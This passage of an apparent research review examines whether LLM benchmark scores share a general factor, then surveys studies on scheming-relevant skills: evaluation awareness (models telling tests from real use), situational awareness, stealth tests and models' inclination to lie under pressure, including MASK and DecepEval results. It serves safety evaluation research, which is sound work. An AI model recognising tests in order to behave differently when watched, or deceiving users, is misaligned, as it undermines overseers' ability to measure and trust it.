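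Small samples make these patterns hard to detect. A correlation of 0.6 among ten models has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, which covers both no relation and a very strong one. In the earlier invented example, the correlation among models released close together was 0.20 if the two scores shared one input but no ability, and 0.56 if they also shared an ability that depended partly on that input. An analyst would need about 45 independent models from the same window to have a good chance of telling these cases apart, which is more than frontier developers release in six months. A wider window would include more models but would also bring back the trend over time.

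Listing a model once for each reasoning setting, or adding many fine-tuned copies, doesn't solve the problem of having few independent models. Suppose a sample has ten base models with ten variants each, and 90% of the variation in each of two scores lies between the base models. The 100 entries then carry about as much information about the correlation as 12 independent models. If the measured correlation is 0.6, the confidence interval should run from 0.04 to 0.87, but treating the entries as independent would narrow it to 0.46 to 0.71.

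### Fine-tuned versions of the same base model

One response to this dependence is to analyse each base model's descendants separately. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) does this with data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores for openly available models. The dataset covers more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks: IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions; BIG-Bench Hard; the hardest level of MATH; GPQA; MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; and MUSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The paper treats the base model as a common cause of every skill. All descendants of Llama-3-8B, for instance, inherit the same original compute and training text, so those inputs can't explain why one descendant scores higher than another.

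Scores still vary together within a model family. The first principal component explains 76% of the variance across the whole leaderboard, and from 63% (Qwen2.5-14B) to 91% (Gemma-2-9B) among the descendants of a single base model. This is some of the best evidence that shared variation does not come only from release date and the compute used to train base models. It is weaker evidence for a general ability, because careless fine-tuning can lower a model's scores on every test at once, which would make fine-tuning quality the common cause. The percentages also depend on how the analyst scales the scores. Descendants of one base model differ most on IFEval, which tests instruction following, so it would dominate a component computed from unstandardised scores.

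The components combine the benchmarks differently in some model families. Jin and colleagues compared the three leading components for eight base models. Five, all from the Llama 3 and Qwen2 or 2.5 lines, had nearly identical patterns, while Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and the small Qwen2.5-0.5B differed clearly. A general factor computed from the pooled table is partly an average over families in which skills vary together in different ways.

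Jin and colleagues then tried to infer which capabilities affect which. Their model has three hidden capabilities, *z*, which determine the benchmark scores, *x*:

$$x = Gz, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j<i} w_{ij}\, z_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The matrix *G* converts capabilities into scores and is the same for every base model. The weights *w* measure how strongly an earlier capability affects a later one, and may differ between base models. Each *ε* represents an independent influence, such as the amount of instruction data in fine-tuning, that acts directly on only one capability.

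For each base model, the method first looks for independent influences that could have produced its descendants' scores. It then searches for a single *G* and a single ordering of the capabilities that fit all the base models, trying each way of matching the influences and keeping the match that leaves the influences closest to independent. For descendants of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the method produced a chain in which general problem-solving affects instruction-following, which in turn affects advanced mathematics. The general problem-solving capability corresponds most closely to BIG-Bench Hard.

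Inferring the direction of causation from scores alone requires strong assumptions. Every relation must be linear, although benchmark scores level off near their ceilings. The influences on the scores must be independent of each other, and this assumption fails if a fine-tuner adds instruction data and mathematics data together. The method tolerates small violations. The influences also must not follow a bell curve, because then "A affects B" and "B affects A" would predict the same pattern of scores. Finally, the causal chain can't contain loops, which excludes the mutualism model from the start, because in that model mathematics and general problem-solving can improve each other.

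Even when the assumptions hold exactly, the data don't determine how strongly general problem-solving affects instruction-following. Jin and colleagues prove that their method recovers each capability only up to a mixture with the capabilities before it. Their fitted weights for this effect are 2.76, 1.52, 2.00 and 1.70 for the four base models. If instruction-following is redefined as itself minus 1.52 times general problem-solving, the weights become 1.24, 0, 0.48 and 0.18, and the model fits exactly as well. The data can show that the strength of the effect differs between base models, but its absolute size depends on how instruction-following is defined. The researchers chose the definition that matched IFEval best.

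The chain is also sensitive to the choice of base models. Jin and colleagues left out Qwen2-7B because the fit was best without it, and they warn that their causal conclusions apply only to the remaining four. In a 2025 blog post with the same title, they report adding two smaller base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The link from instruction-following to mathematics held up, but the supposed general capability became a trade-off between reasoning and instruction-following. The fragile link is therefore the one from general capability, which is the link that bears on whether general ability drives specific skills.

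They tested the sturdier link directly by fine-tuning four base models on roughly 500 instruction-following examples drawn from IFEval:

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

Mathematics scores improved in the two Qwen models but not in Llama or Gemma, even though the latter two had larger gains on IFEval. The mathematics gains are small enough that a few better-formatted answers could account for them. Jin and colleagues suggest that some of the improvement on MATH may come from following instructions more closely rather than from better mathematics.

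The scores of ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B changed more unevenly. On average, they rose from the base model's 36% to 82% on IFEval and from 29% to 55% on MATH, but fell from 40% to 32% on GPQA and from 53% to 49% on MMLU-Pro. Burnell, Hardy and their colleagues also found that instruction tuning was associated with gains in some skills and losses in others, but here all the versions had the same base model.

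However, comparing descendants of one base model also restricts the range of general ability. Jin and colleagues found that BIG-Bench Hard scores follow the compute spent on the base model fairly closely and that fine-tuning changes them little. If these scores are a reasonable measure of general ability, holding the base model constant removes most of the variation in it, much as subtracting the effect of compute can.

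### Different sizes and different families

General ability varies across model sizes within one family, but training compute varies with it. Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes almost nine times as much compute as training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same text.

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, set a comparison of this kind beside one between families. They tested eight open models from four families on two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and on a set of dialogue games that included Taboo and several versions of Wordle. Llama-3.3-70B beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on both benchmarks, and by a wider margin on three of the games. (The version numbers differ, so size was not the only change.)

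They then compared Llama-3.3-70B with Qwen2.5-72B, which is almost the same size but comes from another developer. The two models scored nearly the same on the two benchmarks but differed more on several games, including two versions of Wordle in which the model gets extra help. An index built from the benchmarks would have placed the models close together despite the large difference in how well they play.

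This example shows that models with equal general scores can differ in specific skills, but two models are too few to show how common such differences are. Question-answering benchmarks may also be too coarse to detect a real gap in general ability between the two. Momentè and colleagues also required every model to average more than 70% on IFEval, which excludes the weakest models and narrows the range.

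Across all eight models, they correlated both kinds of test with tests of narrower abilities. Working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly with the games but not with the benchmarks. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which counts the pairs of models that two tests put in the same order. With eight models, it has to reach about 0.64 to be significant. Even if working memory mattered equally for games and benchmarks, one correlation could fall just above that threshold and the other just below it, which would look like a difference between the two kinds of test.

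## Experiments that change the inputs

The four explanations of a pooled correlation of 0.90 predict different results only when someone intervenes, so an experiment can sometimes distinguish them when even a careful comparison of released models can't fully do so. Suppose a researcher makes two copies of a model, with the same compute, original text and release date, and gives only one of them extra training in mathematics. If that copy also gets better at planning, the mathematics training is the reason, apart from chance, which repeated runs can measure.

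Unlike statistical adjustment, an experiment doesn't require measuring every input or fitting a trend line of the right shape. This helps most with test-task preparation, which outsiders can't measure but can add to.

### Equal preparation for old and new models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, used this approach to ask why newer models seem to make better use of compute. They tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and split them at November 2023. Around then, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as mixing instruction data into the pretraining text. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted accuracy *A* to pretraining compute *C*:

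$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *c*ₑ marks the compute at which scores start to rise above it, and *ε* is noise. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same fine-tuning and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, some of them from chance level, and the gap on both benchmarks shrank to half a point, too small to distinguish from zero.

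The researchers also created a lead deliberately by fine-tuning copies of the older models, which put the copies 9 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22 points on GSM8K. The difference disappeared when they then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals.

Changing only the form of the questions had a similar effect. ARC and HellaSwag test school-level knowledge and common sense, and a model's answer is normally the one it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer models did no better than older ones on either test. When the researchers listed the answers as options A to D, as MMLU does, newer models led by about 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. On MMLU itself, removing the lettered options nearly eliminated the lead. Most of the newer models' improvement was therefore in answering multiple-choice questions rather than in knowledge.

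The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably improves a model's mathematics as well as its familiarity with the format. The newer models' lead may therefore have reflected real mathematical ability. But a developer could evidently get the same lead by training on such problems, without more pretraining compute.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reused the same fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks, which the material suited less well:

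| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before (points) | Size of the gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MUSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The lead remained statistically significant on MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro options to four, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

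The fine-tuning also shifted apparent emergence, in which a skill stays at chance level up to some scale and then improves quickly, to smaller models. Among the older models, MMLU scores rose above chance only at about 1.3 × 10²² calculations of pretraining compute, roughly the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, scores rose above chance at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. A straight line against the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. The smaller models probably had some of the relevant knowledge before fine-tuning but could not use it in the test's format.

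Preparation is therefore a shared input. It became more common after late 2023 and raised scores on both a knowledge test and a mathematics test, although the material that helped was different for each test. It probably causes some of the correlation between such tests across release dates, and controlling for compute would not remove that part.

### One dimension after equal fine-tuning

Preparation can also make scores disagree, because developers prepare their models for different tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks, covering language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on each benchmark's training set, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

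The study compared benchmarks' rankings of models using Kendall's rank correlation, or tau (the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders). Without fine-tuning, the average tau was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. With identical fine-tuning, the average tau was 0.76, or agreement on 88% of model pairs. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a question-answering test, the average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, a much weaker form of preparation, raised the overall average only to 0.61.

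The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86% across all models, and from 74% to 93% among the 26 Qwen models. By the earlier formula, the rise across all models corresponds to an increase in the average correlation from about 0.69 to 0.85. The ratio of variance specific to one benchmark to variance shared by the benchmarks fell from about 0.46 to 0.17.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single factor dominates what they call model potential, and that unequal preparation had obscured it. If one developer trains on medical questions and another on grammar, their models will rank differently on medical and grammar tests even if both models are equally capable of learning either subject. Their conclusion favours the "deep" explanation of correlated scores. Fine-tuning doesn't seem to have created the common factor. The researchers also ranked the base models by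 how well those models predicted text written in 2025, after their release, and this ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at a tau of 0.78.

However, models' scores on the common dimension also rise with pretraining compute, which varies enormously in this sample. Among the models with published figures, Llama 3 8B used more than 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest Pythia model. If compute improved 24 unrelated skills separately, benchmarks would still rank such models in nearly the same order. Agreement was very different in groups with a wide or narrow range of compute:

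| Models compared | Tau without fine-tuning | Tau after identical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pythia family | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Qwen family | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Yi family | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Pythia's developers trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens and varied their size, which makes the family close to an experiment on compute. Compute increases 171-fold from the smallest model to the largest, and after fine-tuning the benchmarks agree on which model is better in 94% of pairs. The Yi models differ less than twofold in compute, and the benchmarks agree on only 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

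We'd expect this whether the common dimension were compute itself or a general ability that depends almost entirely on compute. Range restriction also lowers agreement in the narrow groups. The weak agreement that remains could come from a general ability that compute doesn't fully determine, from differences in data quality, or from both. Zhang and colleagues changed preparation but left compute as the developers had chosen it, so their study is still observational with respect to compute.

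The sample is also limited. The method requires benchmarks with a training set and models that outsiders can fine-tune, which rules out many recent benchmarks and some commercial models. No model had more than 14 billion parameters. Only two benchmarks, NQ-Open and GSM8K, asked models to write an answer, and most of the others were multiple-choice. The researchers also dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning, so the results apply to skills that brief training can improve.

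*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) reports a small test of a more demanding skill. Four base models kept the same order on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, after identical fine-tuning on 70,000 examples. Four models would keep their order by chance one time in 24. The result is evidence that rankings persist after fine-tuning, but the test covers only one skill, so it can't show whether models rank similarly across different skills.

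Rankings may depend on how much fine-tuning the models get. *No Second Run* (2026) measures a model's initial score and its gain for each tenfold increase in post-training data, and finds that a model with a lower initial score can overtake one that learns more slowly. Suppose one model starts at 40% and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while another starts at 30% and gains 10. Both reach 50% after a hundredfold increase. A single ranking therefore can't capture a model's potential, which includes at least its initial score and its rate of gain.

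The choice of fine-tuning material also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn, and its score on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points. Preparing every model with the same material can therefore favour the models that the material suits.

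Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led a model to rewarded answers. The model practises first on one solved example, then on the benchmark's questions without their solutions, earning a reward when an answer matches its most frequent answer to that question. Before this training, models that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning outscored their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by an average of 27 points. After every model received the training, the average lead almost vanished, though a model that DeepSeek had trained on a stronger model's output kept an advantage.

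### Training one skill and testing others

If mathematics training raises a general ability, scores on unrelated tests should rise too. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this by training Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions that a larger model had written. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward for a correct final answer. The table gives average scores, with the better at mathematics of two imitation-trained versions:

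| Tests | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning, without ACPBench | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |
| Non-reasoning, without CoQA | 57.5 | 27.6 | 61.6 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but its four individual scores average 51.0.)

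The rows that exclude ACPBench (a planning test) and CoQA (a test of conversational questions) are probably the better guide. The base model scored only about 10% on each, perhaps partly because it didn't give answers in the expected form. All three trained versions scored between 65% and 69% on ACPBench, which suggests that they learned something simpler than planning. Without these tests, each point that reinforcement learning added in mathematics came with a gain of a little over a third of a point in other reasoning and about a seventh of a point on non-reasoning tests.

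Imitation raised the mathematics average by 22 points, but it hardly improved other reasoning once ACPBench is excluded, and it cut the non-reasoning average by more than half. A model can therefore improve greatly at mathematics without improving in general ability. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning when they tested more than 20 existing models. They also found that imitation changed the model's behaviour far more than reinforcement learning did, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics. On IFEval, one imitation-trained version's word predictions differed from the base model's about 15 times as much as the reinforcement-trained version's did.

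Other work supports the difference between methods but shows that answer format can easily exaggerate transfer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples and then tested them on 500 MATH problems. Accuracy rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The base model scored low largely because it didn't follow the answer template, so the paper attributes the real transfer to the reinforcement stage, which added about 10 of the 52 points gained.

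Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared observational and experimental evidence in *Breaking Barriers*. Across 18 existing models, reinforcement learning had raised accuracy by an average of 2.87 points in the subjects it covered and lowered it by 3.19 points elsewhere. Since these models also differed in their training data and methods, the researchers trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model three times with the same settings, using 40,000 problems from a different area each time (mathematics, programming or knowledge-heavy subjects). Training on mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither improved results on knowledge-heavy tests such as law and medicine. Training on knowledge-heavy subjects did improve mathematics and programming. This one-way transfer is hard to explain by a single ability behind all the tests.

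Some transfer looks more like better use of existing skills than the growth of new ones. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model scoring the answers, improved performance in mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. Chat prompts contain little mathematics, so the base model probably already had much of the skill. This fits Wang and Heckel's finding that brief practice closed most of the gap between base and fine-tuned models.

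*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on cognition tasks, despite doing poorly at the games. The paper suggests that skill at satisfying several constraints carried over. But the model had little game skill to transfer, and it may just have learned to answer in the required form, which the training also rewarded.

### What happens to a skill nobody trains

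These experiments suggest that training one skill may improve a similar untrained skill, but not reliably. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on logic problems raised accuracy on a logic test to about 97%, while models trained on mathematics or science levelled off at roughly 30%. Scores on a puzzle test barely moved unless the model trained on puzzles. The paper suggests that pretraining text contains little logic or puzzle material, so other training would have little to build on. Transfer from puzzles to mathematics can be stronger. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that puzzle training often improved mathematics, although training on a single puzzle dataset often lowered programming scores.

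Training can even raise scores on one test of a skill without raising them on another. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) studied reasoning about what others know or believe, one of the proposed components of scheming. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on every combination of three datasets. Training on a dataset raised scores on it by about 65, 35 or 22 points, depending on the dataset. On OpenToM, which none of the models had seen, the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step.

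One trained model scored 94% on questions about four nested beliefs (what A thinks that B thinks that C thinks that D thinks) but only 73% on questions about a single belief. A model that tracked the characters' beliefs should score higher on the single-belief questions, so this one had probably learned regularities in the stories instead. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) found more transfer between datasets of this kind, but no change in mathematics scores. Both papers used small models, and larger ones may generalise better.

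Suppose developers never train on anything like a private stealth test. If stealth behaves like the 24 benchmarks, more pretraining compute would still raise the score a model could reach after training on similar tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming might raise it by less, if the stealth tasks need similar reasoning. But without training on similar tasks, the score the safety team sees could stay low, as MMLU scores did for small models that had not been trained on multiple-choice questions.

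A model may fail stealth tests only because the tasks are unfamiliar, which weakens the argument that a model that fails them is almost certainly incapable of severe harm through scheming. An evaluator with access to the model could check for this by fine-tuning a copy on similar tasks and repeating the tests.

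## Correlational studies of skills relevant to scheming

Fine-tuning a copy of a model can show what that model can do, but published claims that scheming-relevant skills rise with general capability are based mostly on correlations across released models. Few of the underlying studies hold release date, compute or model family fixed.

### Safety benchmarks and the capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for this work in *Safetywashing*. They suspected that many safety benchmarks actually measure general capability, which would let a developer present a larger model as a safer one.

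They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. They standardised the scores and took the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variance. A model's capability score is its position on that component, and ranges from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, counting a higher benchmark score as safer. They also correlated the safety benchmarks with compute estimates, which they had for 21 of the models.

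| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting users' tricks for getting harmful answers | −0.31 | −0.15 |
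| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 0.68 on average, and by that standard ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench look like capability benchmarks too. *Safetywashing* concludes that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely measure capability and compute.

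Where the correlations with capability are strong, the correlations with compute are almost identical, so the study can't separate the effect of ability from that of compute. Among 27 base models, the capability score correlated with compute at 0.97. If the figure for chat models were 0.95, controlling for compute would reduce the correlation between ETHICS and capability from 0.82 to about 0.25 (95% interval roughly −0.2 to 0.6). Even that drop would not rule out a shared ability, since controlling for compute can remove the effect of ability too.

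The study didn't hold date or family fixed either, and eight of its 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen1.5. This hardly matters for the study's own purpose, because a developer that trains a larger model will probably get a higher ETHICS score whatever the mechanism, and shouldn't advertise that as progress on safety. But Ren and colleagues also say that a high correlation indicates that a benchmark likely measures capability, and these correlations alone aren't enough to support that inference.

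Later work has found that such correlations can depend heavily on how a benchmark is scored. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, which tests whether models can judge if records of AI agents' actions are safe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated with MMLU at 0.71. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe, correlated with MMLU at only 0.16, although both scores come from the same answers. Across the first nine models alone, the specificity correlation was 0.85.

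### Situational awareness and recognising tests

Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024 to measure what models know about themselves and their circumstances. The 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that scores on the dataset correlate moderately with MMLU scores, and treats this as a reason to doubt that the dataset measures situational awareness specifically. The correlation is weak grounds for that doubt. A model trained on more text about language models should know more about its own situation, and the additional text probably also improves its MMLU score. The two scores could therefore correlate even if the model's knowledge of its situation is real.

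*AwarenessBench* (2026) found that its overall awareness score correlated imperfectly with two capability measures, GPQA Diamond and the Chatbot Arena rating, which is based on users' votes. Two of its narrower abilities, monitoring one's own thinking and keeping a stable self-image, got worse as overall awareness rose. If the overall score includes these two abilities, the overlap raises their correlations with it, so the true relation is probably more negative than reported.

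There is more evidence on evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. Most studies report the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. Needham and colleagues (2025) tested nine frontier models on 1,000 transcripts, and the best reached 0.83.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with newer material and found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Comparing models from one developer removes some differences in training recipe, but the models still differ in release date and probably in compute. The largest rise, from 0.76 to 0.89, was from Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 to its large Claude Opus 4.6.

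The test can also favour some models. Needham and colleagues chose their five questions for how well they worked on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set like this can understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, which is more than the rise from 0.78 to 0.83 they measured across three OpenAI models, so they chose questions separately for each model. Every model Li and colleagues tested also rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than other models' conversations, so the choice of transcripts can change the ranking.

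*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) makes the strongest claim about scaling. The study used linear probes to distinguish test-like prompts from ordinary ones by a model's internal activity. Each probe is the average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt, and a new prompt's score depends on how far its activity points in that direction. Across 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the probes worked better in larger models. The paper describes this as a power law that allows forecasts of deceptive behaviour in future models.

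The researchers held neither date nor compute fixed, and some families contributed only one or two sizes. They also left Qwen models out of the main analysis, citing anomalous patterns and reports that Qwen had seen benchmark data. In the appendix, awareness did not rise with size in those models. The paper reports the score of each network's best layer, and larger networks usually have more layers, so they have more chances to score high by luck.

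In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the probing with more sizes per family, added Qwen back in, and asked each model directly whether each of the 400 prompts came from a test. The models in each family came out within a few months of each other, so release date hardly varies within a family.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
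|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.59 | 51% |

In Gemma 2, both measures fall as the model grows. With 400 prompts, the standard error of an accuracy figure is about 2.5 percentage points, so the drop from 77% to 51% is far too large to be sampling noise in the questions. Some of the differences among the larger Qwen models could be noise. Manek checked for memorised test material and found no sign of it, though he could not rule out that models had read general discussion of AI testing. Results from only two families are enough to reject a power law that applies to every family.

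*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models on 500 of the Needham chat transcripts. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of only 0.07 in AUROC. Within a model family, instruction tuning was associated with gains of 0.05 to 0.17, while switching on a reasoning mode made no reliable difference. Evaluation awareness in these models therefore depends at least as much on post-training as on scale.

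Much of the apparent skill was sensitivity to format. On prompts that separate benchmark layout from the purpose of a test, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model's score fell from 0.68 to 0.51. A model like this has mostly learned what benchmark questions look like. More training text would probably make it better at recognizing them, even if its ability to reason about its situation stayed the same.

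The same study compared six measures related to evaluation awareness and found only one significant correlation among the 15 pairs. This is limited evidence that the skills are separate, because with 35 models a correlation of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.50. In the one significant pair, models that recognised tests better were less easily swayed by the way a harmful request was framed, with a correlation of −0.79. Controlling for the logarithm of model size changed this only to −0.77, so size is an unlikely explanation. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was −0.74. The quality of instruction tuning is a more plausible explanation, since good tuning could improve both skills.

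### Ability and inclination

A model may be able to deceive but seldom do so. Tests of ability measure how well a model can do something, such as recognize a test, while tests of inclination record what it does when it could deceive. General capability should limit the ability to deceive, since a model that can't keep track of what its user knows will struggle to mislead that user for long. Inclination also depends on what developers reward, which can raise or lower it. *Safetywashing* found a similar split, in which general capability had a correlation of 0.82 with moral knowledge but correlated negatively with moral conduct in games and resistance to sycophancy.

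*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) measures how inclined models are to lie. Each of its 1,500 examples has a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false, such as a request to write publicity for a company with an embarrassing record. Separate neutral questions elicit the model's answer when nothing is at stake. If the model answers these consistently but contradicts that answer under pressure, the response counts as a lie.

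Across 27 models from five developers, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy on the neutral questions and −0.60 with honesty, defined as the share of examples without a lie. The researchers did not adjust for date or model family, but they attribute high honesty scores mainly to design decisions and fine-tuning.

Part of the −0.60 correlation comes from how the score defines lying. A model with no consistent answer to the neutral questions can't contradict itself, so it is counted as not lying. Llama 3.2 1B lied on 13% of examples, the lowest rate in the study, but it also had the lowest rate of plainly honest answers, 14%. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *The MASK Benchmark* argued that such cases make the correlation too negative and suggested comparing honest statements with lies directly. When the researchers excluded examples where a model had no consistent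 belief, the correlation stayed negative but became weaker. It disappeared with a stricter version of the score, in which a model is asked ten times and counted as lying if it lies at least once.

Other tests of inclination give correlations of different signs. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) measured deception on ordinary prompts that offer no reason to lie, and found that it tended to be lower in larger models and in newer ones. Exceptions included a rise in one of its two deception scores from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. *DecepEval* (2026) gave AI agents an incentive to deceive in several kinds of work. More capable models generally deceived less when using tools but slightly more when coding. Claude models deceived more than GPT models of similar coding ability, which a forecast based on capability alone would miss. On long tasks, deception rates were often close to 100%, so those tasks could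 hardly distinguish between models.

### A worked example: lying under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* publishes scores for 32 models, which is enough to try the adjustments on real data. To avoid counting confused models as honest, the calculation below divides lies by clear answers (lies plus honest statements). Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of examples and was honest on 47.6%, so its share is 26.6/74.2, or 36%. Grok 2 has the highest share, at 82%.

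The paper gives no capability index, but accuracy on the neutral questions can stand in for one. Eight of the models also have a capability score from *Safetywashing*. The models came out between July 2023 and February 2025. Accuracy correlates with release month at 0.37, lying correlates with it at 0.30, and accuracy and lying correlate with each other at 0.54. The partial correlation is therefore

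$$\frac{0.54 - 0.37 \times 0.30}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.37^2)(1 - 0.30^2)}} = 0.48$$

| Models | Measure of capability | Correlation with lying | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | Accuracy | 0.54 | 0.23 to 0.75 |
| All 32, release month subtracted | Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.15 to 0.71 |
| 24 released in 2024 | Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.41 to 0.86 |
| 7 sizes of Qwen2.5, released together | Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.52 to 0.99 |
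| 8 released from July 2023 to April 2024 | *Safetywashing* score | 0.58 | −0.21 to 0.91 |

Release date explains little of this correlation. The sample's models range from half a billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, and small new models are less accurate than large old ones, so date accounts for only 14% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation is higher among models released in 2024, mainly because that group excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most accurate model and the one with the lowest share of lies. Dropping that model from the full sample raises the correlation from 0.54 to 0.73.

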